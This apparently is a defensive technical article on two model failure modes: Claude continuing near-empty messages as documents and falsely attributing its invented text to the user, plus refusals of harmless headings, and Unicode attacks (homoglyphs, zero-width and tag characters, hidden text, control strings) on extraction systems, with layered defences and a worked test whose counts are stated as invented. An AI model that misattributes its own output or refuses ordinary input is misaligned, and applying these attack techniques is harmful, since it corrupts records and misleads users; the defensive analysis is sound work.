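On Anthropic's interface, with no system prompt, Claude responded to three hyphens by writing a document in 7 to 10 out of 12 runs. The blogger then used a system prompt to tell Claude that it was an AI assistant chatting with a user through a messaging interface. Claude wrote no documents in 24 runs and asked for clarification every time. When the system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", it wrote documents in 9 of 12 runs.

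The 9 of 12 result was with thinking switched off, meaning that Claude didn't reason in writing before it answered. With the same short prompt and thinking switched on, the number fell to 1 of 12. Without any system prompt, thinking made no difference, and Claude wrote documents in 10 of 12 runs. Claude seems to need some hint that it is in a conversation before reasoning helps it notice that a message is empty.

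The samples are large enough to show that the longer system prompt helps, but not that it always works. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 24 runs.

Nicholls got the strange replies in Claude's own app, where Anthropic supplies a system prompt, although the blogger concludes that ordinary chatbots are safe. The blogger had tested system prompts with three hyphens, whereas Nicholls also wrote that something would follow. A system prompt that prevents strange replies to one message may not prevent them for another.

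### Tokens, Markdown or whose turn it is

Tang and colleagues list the episode as a case of glitch tokens, but they cite only Hruss's post and didn't test Opus 5. Hruss attributed the episode to Claude behaving like a base model. A single bad vocabulary entry is also an unlikely cause, because several different strings triggered the effect and Claude responded properly to the same three hyphens once the system prompt mentioned a conversation.

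A badly placed token boundary doesn't explain it either, since "The quick brown fo" stops in the middle of a word and caused no trouble. But boundaries may affect how a continuation begins. After "The Carto", one reply started with ": The Cartographer's Confession" instead of the missing "grapher". This resembles Llama 3.2's failure to complete "processin", but it is only one example, and the blog doesn't show how Claude's tokeniser divides "Cartographer".

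Austin's Nerdy Things blames Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. Three hyphens on a line make a divider in Markdown and two don't, which fits the results. The HTML tag `<hr>` also makes a divider but had no effect, so the blogger thinks the cause is Markdown's grammar rather than the idea of a divider.

The rest of the table doesn't fit this rule. In standard Markdown, `-` and `1.` by themselves are empty list items and `>` is an empty quotation, but none of them triggered the effect. The string `===` did, although by itself it is just text. The effect may depend on how often a string separates parts of a longer document in the training data, whether or not it is valid Markdown.

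The remaining explanation is that Claude loses track of whose turn it is. A commenter on *Edward James Young's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, points out that any base model can predict what a user will write, and that control tokens normally keep chat models from doing so. Opus 5 presumably received those tokens, but it may not have relied on them enough when the message looked unfinished.

This fits both the effect of the system prompt and Claude's claim that the user had written its replies. The blogger saw the same confusion within a single reply. Claude invented a message from a user who was learning to make mooncakes for an elderly grandmother, and broke it off at "Am I". It then wondered what the user had been about to ask and offered advice on the dough.

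Confusion about turns seems the best explanation of what goes wrong, while the punctuation helps determine when it happens. But this doesn't explain why three hyphens work and `1.` doesn't. To separate the explanations, someone would have to change one thing at a time:

- **Tokens:** Send three hyphens as one token and then as three, with the same text and the same markers around it. If only one version triggers the effect, tokenisation is involved. Anthropic would probably have to run this test, because its customers send text and not token numbers.
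- **Markdown:** Compare a line of six # signs with a line of seven. Six make a heading in standard Markdown and seven don't, although the two look almost the same. If Markdown's grammar matters, six should cause far more documents.
- **Turns:** Compare two system prompts of the same length, only one of which mentions a conversation with a user. The blogger's two prompts also differed in length, so the wording may not be the whole reason for their different results.

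Each comparison would need far more than 12 runs per version, given how much the replies vary.

### An apparent fix

Anthropic had made no public comment when Nicholls wrote about the episode in August 2026, and doesn't appear to have made one since. Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and suspected a fix. One of Hruss's readers also thought Anthropic had patched the app.

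But the effect had always been hard to reproduce. Another reader failed more than 30 times in the app and then succeeded through Anthropic's developer interface. A third compared several accounts and found that some never showed the effect. At least one person succeeded only after switching to a different kind of dash. The effect could therefore have disappeared for some users for other reasons, such as a new system prompt.

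It is also unclear which models had the problem. Nicholls thinks it was mostly limited to Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #179 Part 2*, and one of Hruss's readers both report it in Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Mowshowitz at first doubted that the models were behaving like base models, but came to accept it. He also asked Anthropic not to hide the behaviour with a patch, since the company's own evaluations had missed it. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on later Claude models.

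### Empty and nearly empty fields

Nearly empty inputs are common in company records. A scanned page may contain only a ruled line, and people type three hyphens into a form to show they have nothing to enter. A program that sends such an input to a model by itself, with no system prompt, recreates the blogger's test.

Most extraction programs send more than that: a request for certain fields, a line introducing the document, and then its text. If the text is missing, the request looks much like "see the below". In the closest published example, quoted by Mowshowitz, a user asked Claude to put something in its own words, but included only a divider and the opening of a letter, "Dario and Amanda,". Claude wrote the rest of the letter. Nobody has measured how often this happens with a real extraction request, and a detailed system prompt may well make it rare.

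Invented records could be hard to spot. Nicholls's rejection letter had the right form and drew on a real research interest. An extraction prompt often includes a sample record to show the format. If Zoë Lind's invoice is the sample and the next document is blank, the model could return another invoice for Lind with a new number and a plausible amount. Asking the model where it found the number would be useless if it keeps attributing the number to the user, as Opus 5 did with the text it invented. The company would have to compare the record with the text it sent.

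The model can also refuse to answer when a document is nearly empty. In the tests on Anthropic's interface, 10.7% of the 720 requests ended in a refusal, mostly when the message looked like an unfinished document. The heading "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in all 12 runs. Removing the number, or replacing "Cartographer" with "Blacksmith", eliminated the refusals. "Maintenance Log 447:" alone, which could easily be the only readable line on a damaged page, led to a refusal in 4 of 12 runs. A program that treats a refusal as an empty result would drop that heading from the record.

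A program can avoid the simplest cases by checking whether a field contains any letters or digits before it calls the model. None of the triggers in the table would pass this check. The check has to run on the document's text before the program adds its own instructions, because the finished prompt always contains words. A field containing only a heading or salutation would still pass.

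## Testing and protecting a system that extracts or classifies records

Checking for letters and digits keeps blank documents away from the model, but most of the texts that caused trouble in the earlier cases would pass this check. They cause four kinds of error in a finished record. Given Zoë Lind's invoice, a system could omit the amount (a missing field), return 4071928 as the invoice number (an altered identifier), add a due date that the invoice doesn't give (an invented value) or file the invoice under complaints (a wrong class). A record can also fail when the model has read everything correctly, because the answer may not match what the company has on file.

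### Correct readings that match nothing

In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, the developer paultendo tested whether lookalike letters make models misread contracts and similar documents. The tests covered four models, three types of document and more than 130 requests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out no clauses and understood every altered passage, even when lookalikes replaced 57% of the characters.

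That helps someone who wants a summary of a contract, but it can cause trouble in a system that looks up records. Suppose Zoë Lind registered on a device that put a Cyrillic і in her surname, and both the customer database and the invoice contain that spelling. If the model silently changes the letter to a Latin one, an exact search for the name it returns finds no such customer. A program that simply copied the characters would have found the match. The search also fails if the database has the Latin spelling and the model keeps the Cyrillic letter. The models' output in paultendo's tests gave no sign that anything was unusual, so the company may notice the error only when it has a duplicate customer or an unpaid invoice.

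Models can use the rest of the word and the sentence to repair a word like "liability", but an invoice number has no such context. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models can't identify one particular lookalike of the digit 7, although people read it easily. This evidence comes from asking models about the character directly, not from an extraction test, but a model that finds it in place of the 7 in 4071982 can't infer the right digit from the ones around it.

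The closest published measurement of failed matching comes from share trading. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment that altered news headlines on a single day with lookalike letters and hidden text. These changes fooled FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the method. According to paultendo, the 99% is the share of headlines with lookalikes that FinBERT couldn't match to the right company's shares. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70.

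### Little direct evidence

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well current models extract fields from invoices, medical notes or forms after someone alters the text with unusual Unicode characters. Each related study leaves out something important.

Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, attacked six families of models that read forms, receipts and other documents. These models use optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of a page into text and records each word's position. Attacks on whole lines and attacks that changed positions, pixels and text together did the most damage. The study mainly covers layout, so it can't show what a zero-width space in an invoice number would do.

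In an older experiment, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced 25% of the characters with lookalikes in passages from which a model had to pick out an answer. For models trained on clean text, this caused more errors than replacing words or paraphrasing sentences. The answer always stayed intact, so the experiment measured whether damage to the surrounding text prevents a model from finding a value, not whether the model can copy a damaged value. The models tested were also far weaker than today's.

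More recent evidence suggests that odd characters don't always cause errors in large models. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many models still performed notably well when a text contained several times more invisible characters than visible ones. However, a model that performs well on a task may still fail to return every digit in a record.

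Models also make errors on ordinary text. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked 600 test scores that the open model Qwen2.5-14B had extracted from medical notes and found 11 wrong, or 1.83%. At that rate, 3,000 values would include about 55 errors even if the notes contained no unusual characters. Anyone who tested only altered documents would wrongly attribute all of these errors to the alterations.

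### The defences in order

The table lists seven defences in the order in which a record would meet them.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original data | Nothing by itself, but the other checks need it | Everything, unless someone compares it with the result |
| Compare the displayed page with the extracted text | Hidden text and text lost in extraction | Errors the model makes later |
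| Normalise the text | Different encodings of the same character, such as ë | Invisible characters and most lookalikes |
| Remove invisible characters | Broken words and numbers, messages in tag characters | Lookalikes and text in white letters |
| Encode control strings as plain text | False message boundaries | Text that merely resembles a boundary |
| Check each value against its place in the source | Invented values and most altered identifiers | Missing fields, wrong classes and values from the wrong place |
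| Repeat with a model that uses another tokeniser | Errors that depend on one vocabulary | Errors in the text that both models receive |

Keeping the original data means storing the file, the extracted text, the exact prompt, the model's version and its answer. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, most studies of trading systems don't record which inputs each decision used, so an auditor can't reconstruct them. An invoice system that stores only the cleaned text has the same problem, because nobody can tell afterwards whether a Cyrillic letter came from the supplier. Companies that run their own models should also verify the checksum of the tokeniser's file, because Divyanshu (2026) shows in *Tokenizer Tampering* that changing one entry in that file can change the output.

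A program can turn each page into an image, run OCR on it and look for passages that appear in only the OCR result or only the extracted text. A due date in white letters on a white page would be in the extracted text but not in the OCR result. OCR often misreads single characters, so the program has to ignore very small differences and can miss a lookalike character or a zero-width space. This is one reason to check the code points separately.

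Another simple check is to compare a document's tokens per character with those of other documents in the same language. A much higher ratio is a reason to inspect the document. When lookalikes replaced 57% of the characters in paultendo's 95-line contract, it grew from 881 to 4,567 tokens. This check won't catch a single altered letter.

### How normalisation can turn €950 into €9,502

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look the same, like the two ways of storing ë. Compatibility equivalence also covers variants that look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2.

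Unicode has four normalisation forms. NFD splits ë into an e and a diaeresis, while NFC splits it and then recombines it. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants with their plain equivalents. The table shows NFC and NFKC.

| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Zoë, with ë as two code points | Zoë, with ë as one | Zoë, with ë as one |
| Full-width digits, as used in Japanese text | unchanged | ordinary digits |
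| 10² | 10² | 102 |
| 3¼ | 3¼ | 31/4 |
| 4071982 with a zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |
| Lind with a Cyrillic і | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC would therefore turn an area of 10² square metres into 102. If an invoice gives the amount as €950² because a footnote explains the tax, the model receives €9502, which is about ten times too high, and a check against the normalised text will not catch the error.

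The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its advice page *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers. For invoices, this means giving the model NFC text and using NFKC only to compare fields such as customer numbers, which should not contain superscripts. Even in those fields, flagging a superscript is safer than converting it.

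A program should also normalise after joining chunks of text, not just before. If one chunk ends in "Zoe" and the next starts with a combining diaeresis, each chunk is in NFC but the joined text isn't.

### Comparing lookalikes without rewriting them

Normalisation has to leave Cyrillic letters alone because Russian names need them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides a separate method for lookalikes. It converts a string into a "skeleton" by applying NFD, deleting invisible characters, replacing each remaining character with a standard representative of its shape, and applying NFD again. (Text that runs from right to left needs an extra step.) Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are equal:

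> X ≅ Y if and only if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

The name Lind has the same skeleton whether its i is Latin or Cyrillic, so a program can find the customer despite the mismatch. But the skeleton must never replace the original. In the Consortium's data, the digit 1 has the same representative as the lower-case letter l, so the skeleton of 4071982 contains a letter. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode. Different product codes, such as A1 and Al, can have the same skeleton, so a match is only a reason to look more closely.

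The same standard describes a test for mixed scripts. Each character has a set of scripts in which it can occur, and the test takes the intersection of the sets for the whole string. L belongs only to Latin and і only to Cyrillic, so their intersection is empty and the test flags the name. The test can miss letters substituted for digits, since ordinary digits can occur in any script. If someone replaces the zero in 4071982 with a Cyrillic О, the intersection is Cyrillic and the string counts as unmixed. A rule that invoice numbers may contain only the digits 0 to 9 would catch the substitution.

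Some programs rewrite lookalike characters. By default, paultendo's tool changes only words that contain Latin letters, so that it leaves Russian words intact. Its stricter setting replaces every lookalike it knows, which would put Latin letters into a Russian customer's name.

### Which invisible characters to remove

A program that removes invisible characters needs a list of them, and a complete list is hard to draw up. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 code points in Unicode's "control" and "format" categories. In a terminal, a text document and a table file, 130 of them had no visible effect, but according to the paper this can change with the program and the surrounding text. The two categories also omit some invisible characters, such as the Korean fillers and variation selectors (which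 choose between different forms of a character) included in the Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters*. Unicode keeps a full list under the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point.

Deleting everything on that list would damage ordinary text:

| Text | Invisible character | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Persian for "a letter" | zero-width non-joiner | the word means "names" |
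| Malayalam for "eyewitness" | zero-width non-joiner | incorrect spelling |
| Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" | zero-width joiner | the "Sri" looks wrong |
| Thai or Khmer sentence | zero-width space | the marks between words disappear |
| Emoji of a family | zero-width joiner | several separate people |
| Flag of Scotland | tag characters | a black flag |

The first three examples come from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. The zero-width space example comes from *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the consortium's main standard. UnicodeFYI's *Default Ignorable* mentions the joiner's role in emoji. Blanket rules have already caused trouble for users. In the bug report *Cannot create a username containing a Zero width joiner*, rathne writes that users of the Sinhala Wikipedia couldn't register certain names because the software rejected a joiner that their spelling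 requires.

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* suggests allowing joiners only where they have an effect. A non-joiner is acceptable between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. In Indic scripts, either joiner may follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel. A joiner between two digits meets neither condition, so a program can safely remove it from an invoice number. Emoji need a separate exception. The rules leave some ambiguity. In Tamil, most of the sequences they allow look the same with or without the joiner.

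In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Unicode experts Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose a list of "misplaced" invisible characters that software should display as a missing-character symbol instead of hiding. The list includes tag characters outside valid emoji, so software that followed it would have exposed the ones in the "funding" campaign. The reasons they give for the change include the use of invisible characters to hide instructions to AI systems. A draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) contains new requirements for variation selectors but doesn't mention the wider list.

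A single zero-width space between two digits isn't on the list, so our altered invoice number would still look normal. Unicode's rules have to work for text in general, but a company knows what its own fields should contain, so it can remove every invisible character from an invoice number or an amount, keep joiners in names where the script needs them, and send anything else to a person. The program should clean a copy, so that the original is kept as evidence, and record where each character in the copy came from in the original.

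The system should encode control strings as ordinary tokens after this cleaning, because removing an invisible character can restore a control string that the character had split.

### Checking each value against its source

After the model has answered, a program can look for every returned value in the source text. Suppose S is the source, v is the value and N is a function that removes harmless differences, such as line breaks. The program accepts v only if it finds start and end positions i and j for which

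> N(S[i:j]) = N(v)

The program should find these positions itself, because a model can invent a position as easily as a value. The function N has to be narrow, because a broad one such as NFKC would make €950² and €9502 count as the same amount. But if N is too narrow, the program will reject a name in which the model has correctly replaced a Cyrillic letter with its Latin lookalike. In that case the program can compare the skeletons of the two names, accept the match provisionally and store both spellings.

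The program must also reject a match that stops partway through a longer number. If a model returns 4071 for 4071982, a search of the source will still find those four digits. The program can detect the longer number only if an earlier step has removed any invisible characters.

This check catches an invented due date because the date isn't in the source. A value taken from hidden text passes unless the program searches only the text displayed on the page. A due date calculated from "payable within 30 days" has no exact match in the source, so the program should check the invoice date and the period, then calculate the due date itself. The check also misses a value that occurs in the document but belongs to something else, such as a deposit that the model returns as the total.

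Omissions are harder to detect because the check starts from the values in the output. If the model leaves the amount empty, the check has nothing to look up and the field passes. To find omissions, a program has to start from the source. It can search for everything that looks like an amount, a date or a seven-digit number and require the answer to account for each one. It can also count the lines in a table or compare their sum with the total.

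Fixed patterns work well for finding data that has a fixed format. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three kinds of software for finding personal data, and none was best at everything. Presidio, a tool that uses fixed rules, was perfect at finding US social security numbers and internet addresses, and the language model did worse on both. Names have no fixed format, so a pattern won't reliably find a customer the model left out.

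A class label such as "invoice" usually has no source passage. A program can ask the model to quote the words that support the label, then check that those words appear in the text, but a match doesn't prove that the model interpreted them correctly or considered the rest of the text.

### Why valid JSON proves so little

A JSON schema specifies the output's fields and the type of value each may contain. The invoice numbers 4071928 and 4071982 have the same type, so the schema accepts either. It also accepts an answer with no amount if that field is optional. A required field can lead the model to invent a value, such as a due date, that the document doesn't contain. Every field that may be absent from a document should therefore allow an explicit "not found".

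A schema prevents formatting errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports that enforcing the output structure was highly effective against malformed JSON in extracts from doctors' notes, but it lists transcription errors and invented diagnosis codes as separate problems. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), parsers could not read 31 answers in JSON, 78 in XML and 112 in YAML. All but three of these failures came from models that repeated themselves endlessly. A parser can detect an unreadable answer, but it will accept an invented date in a valid record.

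### A second model with another tokeniser

A company can catch some of these errors by running the same records through a second model with a different tokeniser, which will usually split a troublesome name differently. If one model replaces "fortawesome" with another word and the other copies it correctly, the company knows to check that record. Developers often reuse tokenisers, so models from different companies may share one, and the company has to compare their vocabularies to find out.

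Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence, because both will report a hidden due date if both receive it, and both will omit an amount that the extraction program lost.

garak, a program for testing language models, has a ready-made test that asks a model to repeat up to 100 suspect vocabulary entries, and a longer version with its full list. Many of the entries, such as SolidGoldMagikarp, are known from GPT-2's vocabulary and may be harmless in a newer model. A company can make a more useful list from its own customers, suppliers and products, and ask the model to copy each name.

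### A worked test with 3,000 records

All the counts in this example are invented for illustration. A company selects 3,000 old invoices and letters at random, and staff record the correct name, invoice number, amount, due date and class for each. The company keeps a clean version of every record and makes one altered version, using six changes on 500 records each:

- a zero-width space in the invoice number
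- a Cyrillic letter in the customer's name, on both the invoice and in the database
- a hidden due date where the page gives none
- a control string before the amount
- a name that the model's vocabulary handles badly
- an invisible character in the word that decides the class

The next table counts errors that would enter the company's records without a warning. The last column covers only names that the model read correctly. Each row adds one defence to those above it. The table has no row for keeping the original data because doing so doesn't change the counts.

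| Stage | Missing field | Altered identifier | Invented or hidden value | Wrong class | No database match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version, no defences | 12 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Altered version, no defences | 72 | 126 | 309 | 65 | 470 |
| Compare page and text | 72 | 126 | 9 | 65 | 470 |
| Normalise and match names by skeleton | 72 | 126 | 9 | 65 | 0 |
| Remove invisible characters | 72 | 86 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
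| Encode control strings as text | 14 | 86 | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Check values against the source | 14 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Repeat with a second model | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The model correctly cleaned 470 of the 500 names with Cyrillic letters, but each cleaned name caused a failed match. Encoding the control strings cut missing fields from 72 to 14. The source check then removed most of the altered identifiers and invented values, but the 14 fields were still missing. The second model found 10 of the values that the first had left out.

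The clean version also has to go through all the defences, because they can damage good records or send too many of them to a person. If the checks flag 90 correct records out of 3,000, staff will review 3% of all invoices unnecessarily. The batch also needs some Persian names, superscripts and emoji so that the test can detect damage from careless cleaning.

Test sets for classifiers need examples of every class. Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, compared clean program code with four kinds of altered code, each at five levels from 20% to 100%, which is a good way to see when a model starts to fail. But they asked whether the code matched a description, and the right answer was always yes, so a model that answered yes every time would have had a perfect score.

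### What zero errors can prove

The final row contains no invented or hidden values, but that doesn't mean their true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the records are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 records is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of records gives nearly the same answer. A company with 100,000 similar records a month could therefore still have about 100 of these errors. For the five wrong classes, the upper bound is about 0.35%.

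The 0.1% bound applies to the whole mixture of records. Only 500 of them had a hidden due date, so the bound for those records is 0.6%. By the same calculation, paultendo's 130 requests without a misreading are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, even if we treat them as a random sample from one model.

Invoice errors may not be independent. If all 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers and errors depend on the supplier's template, the company has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the bound is closer to 10%. If the company adjusted its rules to fix errors in the first batch, it also needs a fresh batch for the final test.

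None of this limits an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose one possible customer name in 5,000 gets past every check. A random test of 3,000 names has about a 55% chance of missing all such names. An attacker needs to find only one and can then put it on every invoice, so the failure rate for those invoices may be close to 100%. *Bad Characters* found damaging changes using only the model's output. A username that a model can't repeat would keep working as an attack until the company changed the model.

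A rule that applies to every input protects against attackers better than a low error rate does. If the program rejects any invoice number that contains characters other than the digits 0 to 9, no zero-width space or Cyrillic О can get through, however many times an attacker tries. Names can't have such a strict rule, so the company can run its own search for names that fail and limit how often outsiders can submit a document and see the result.
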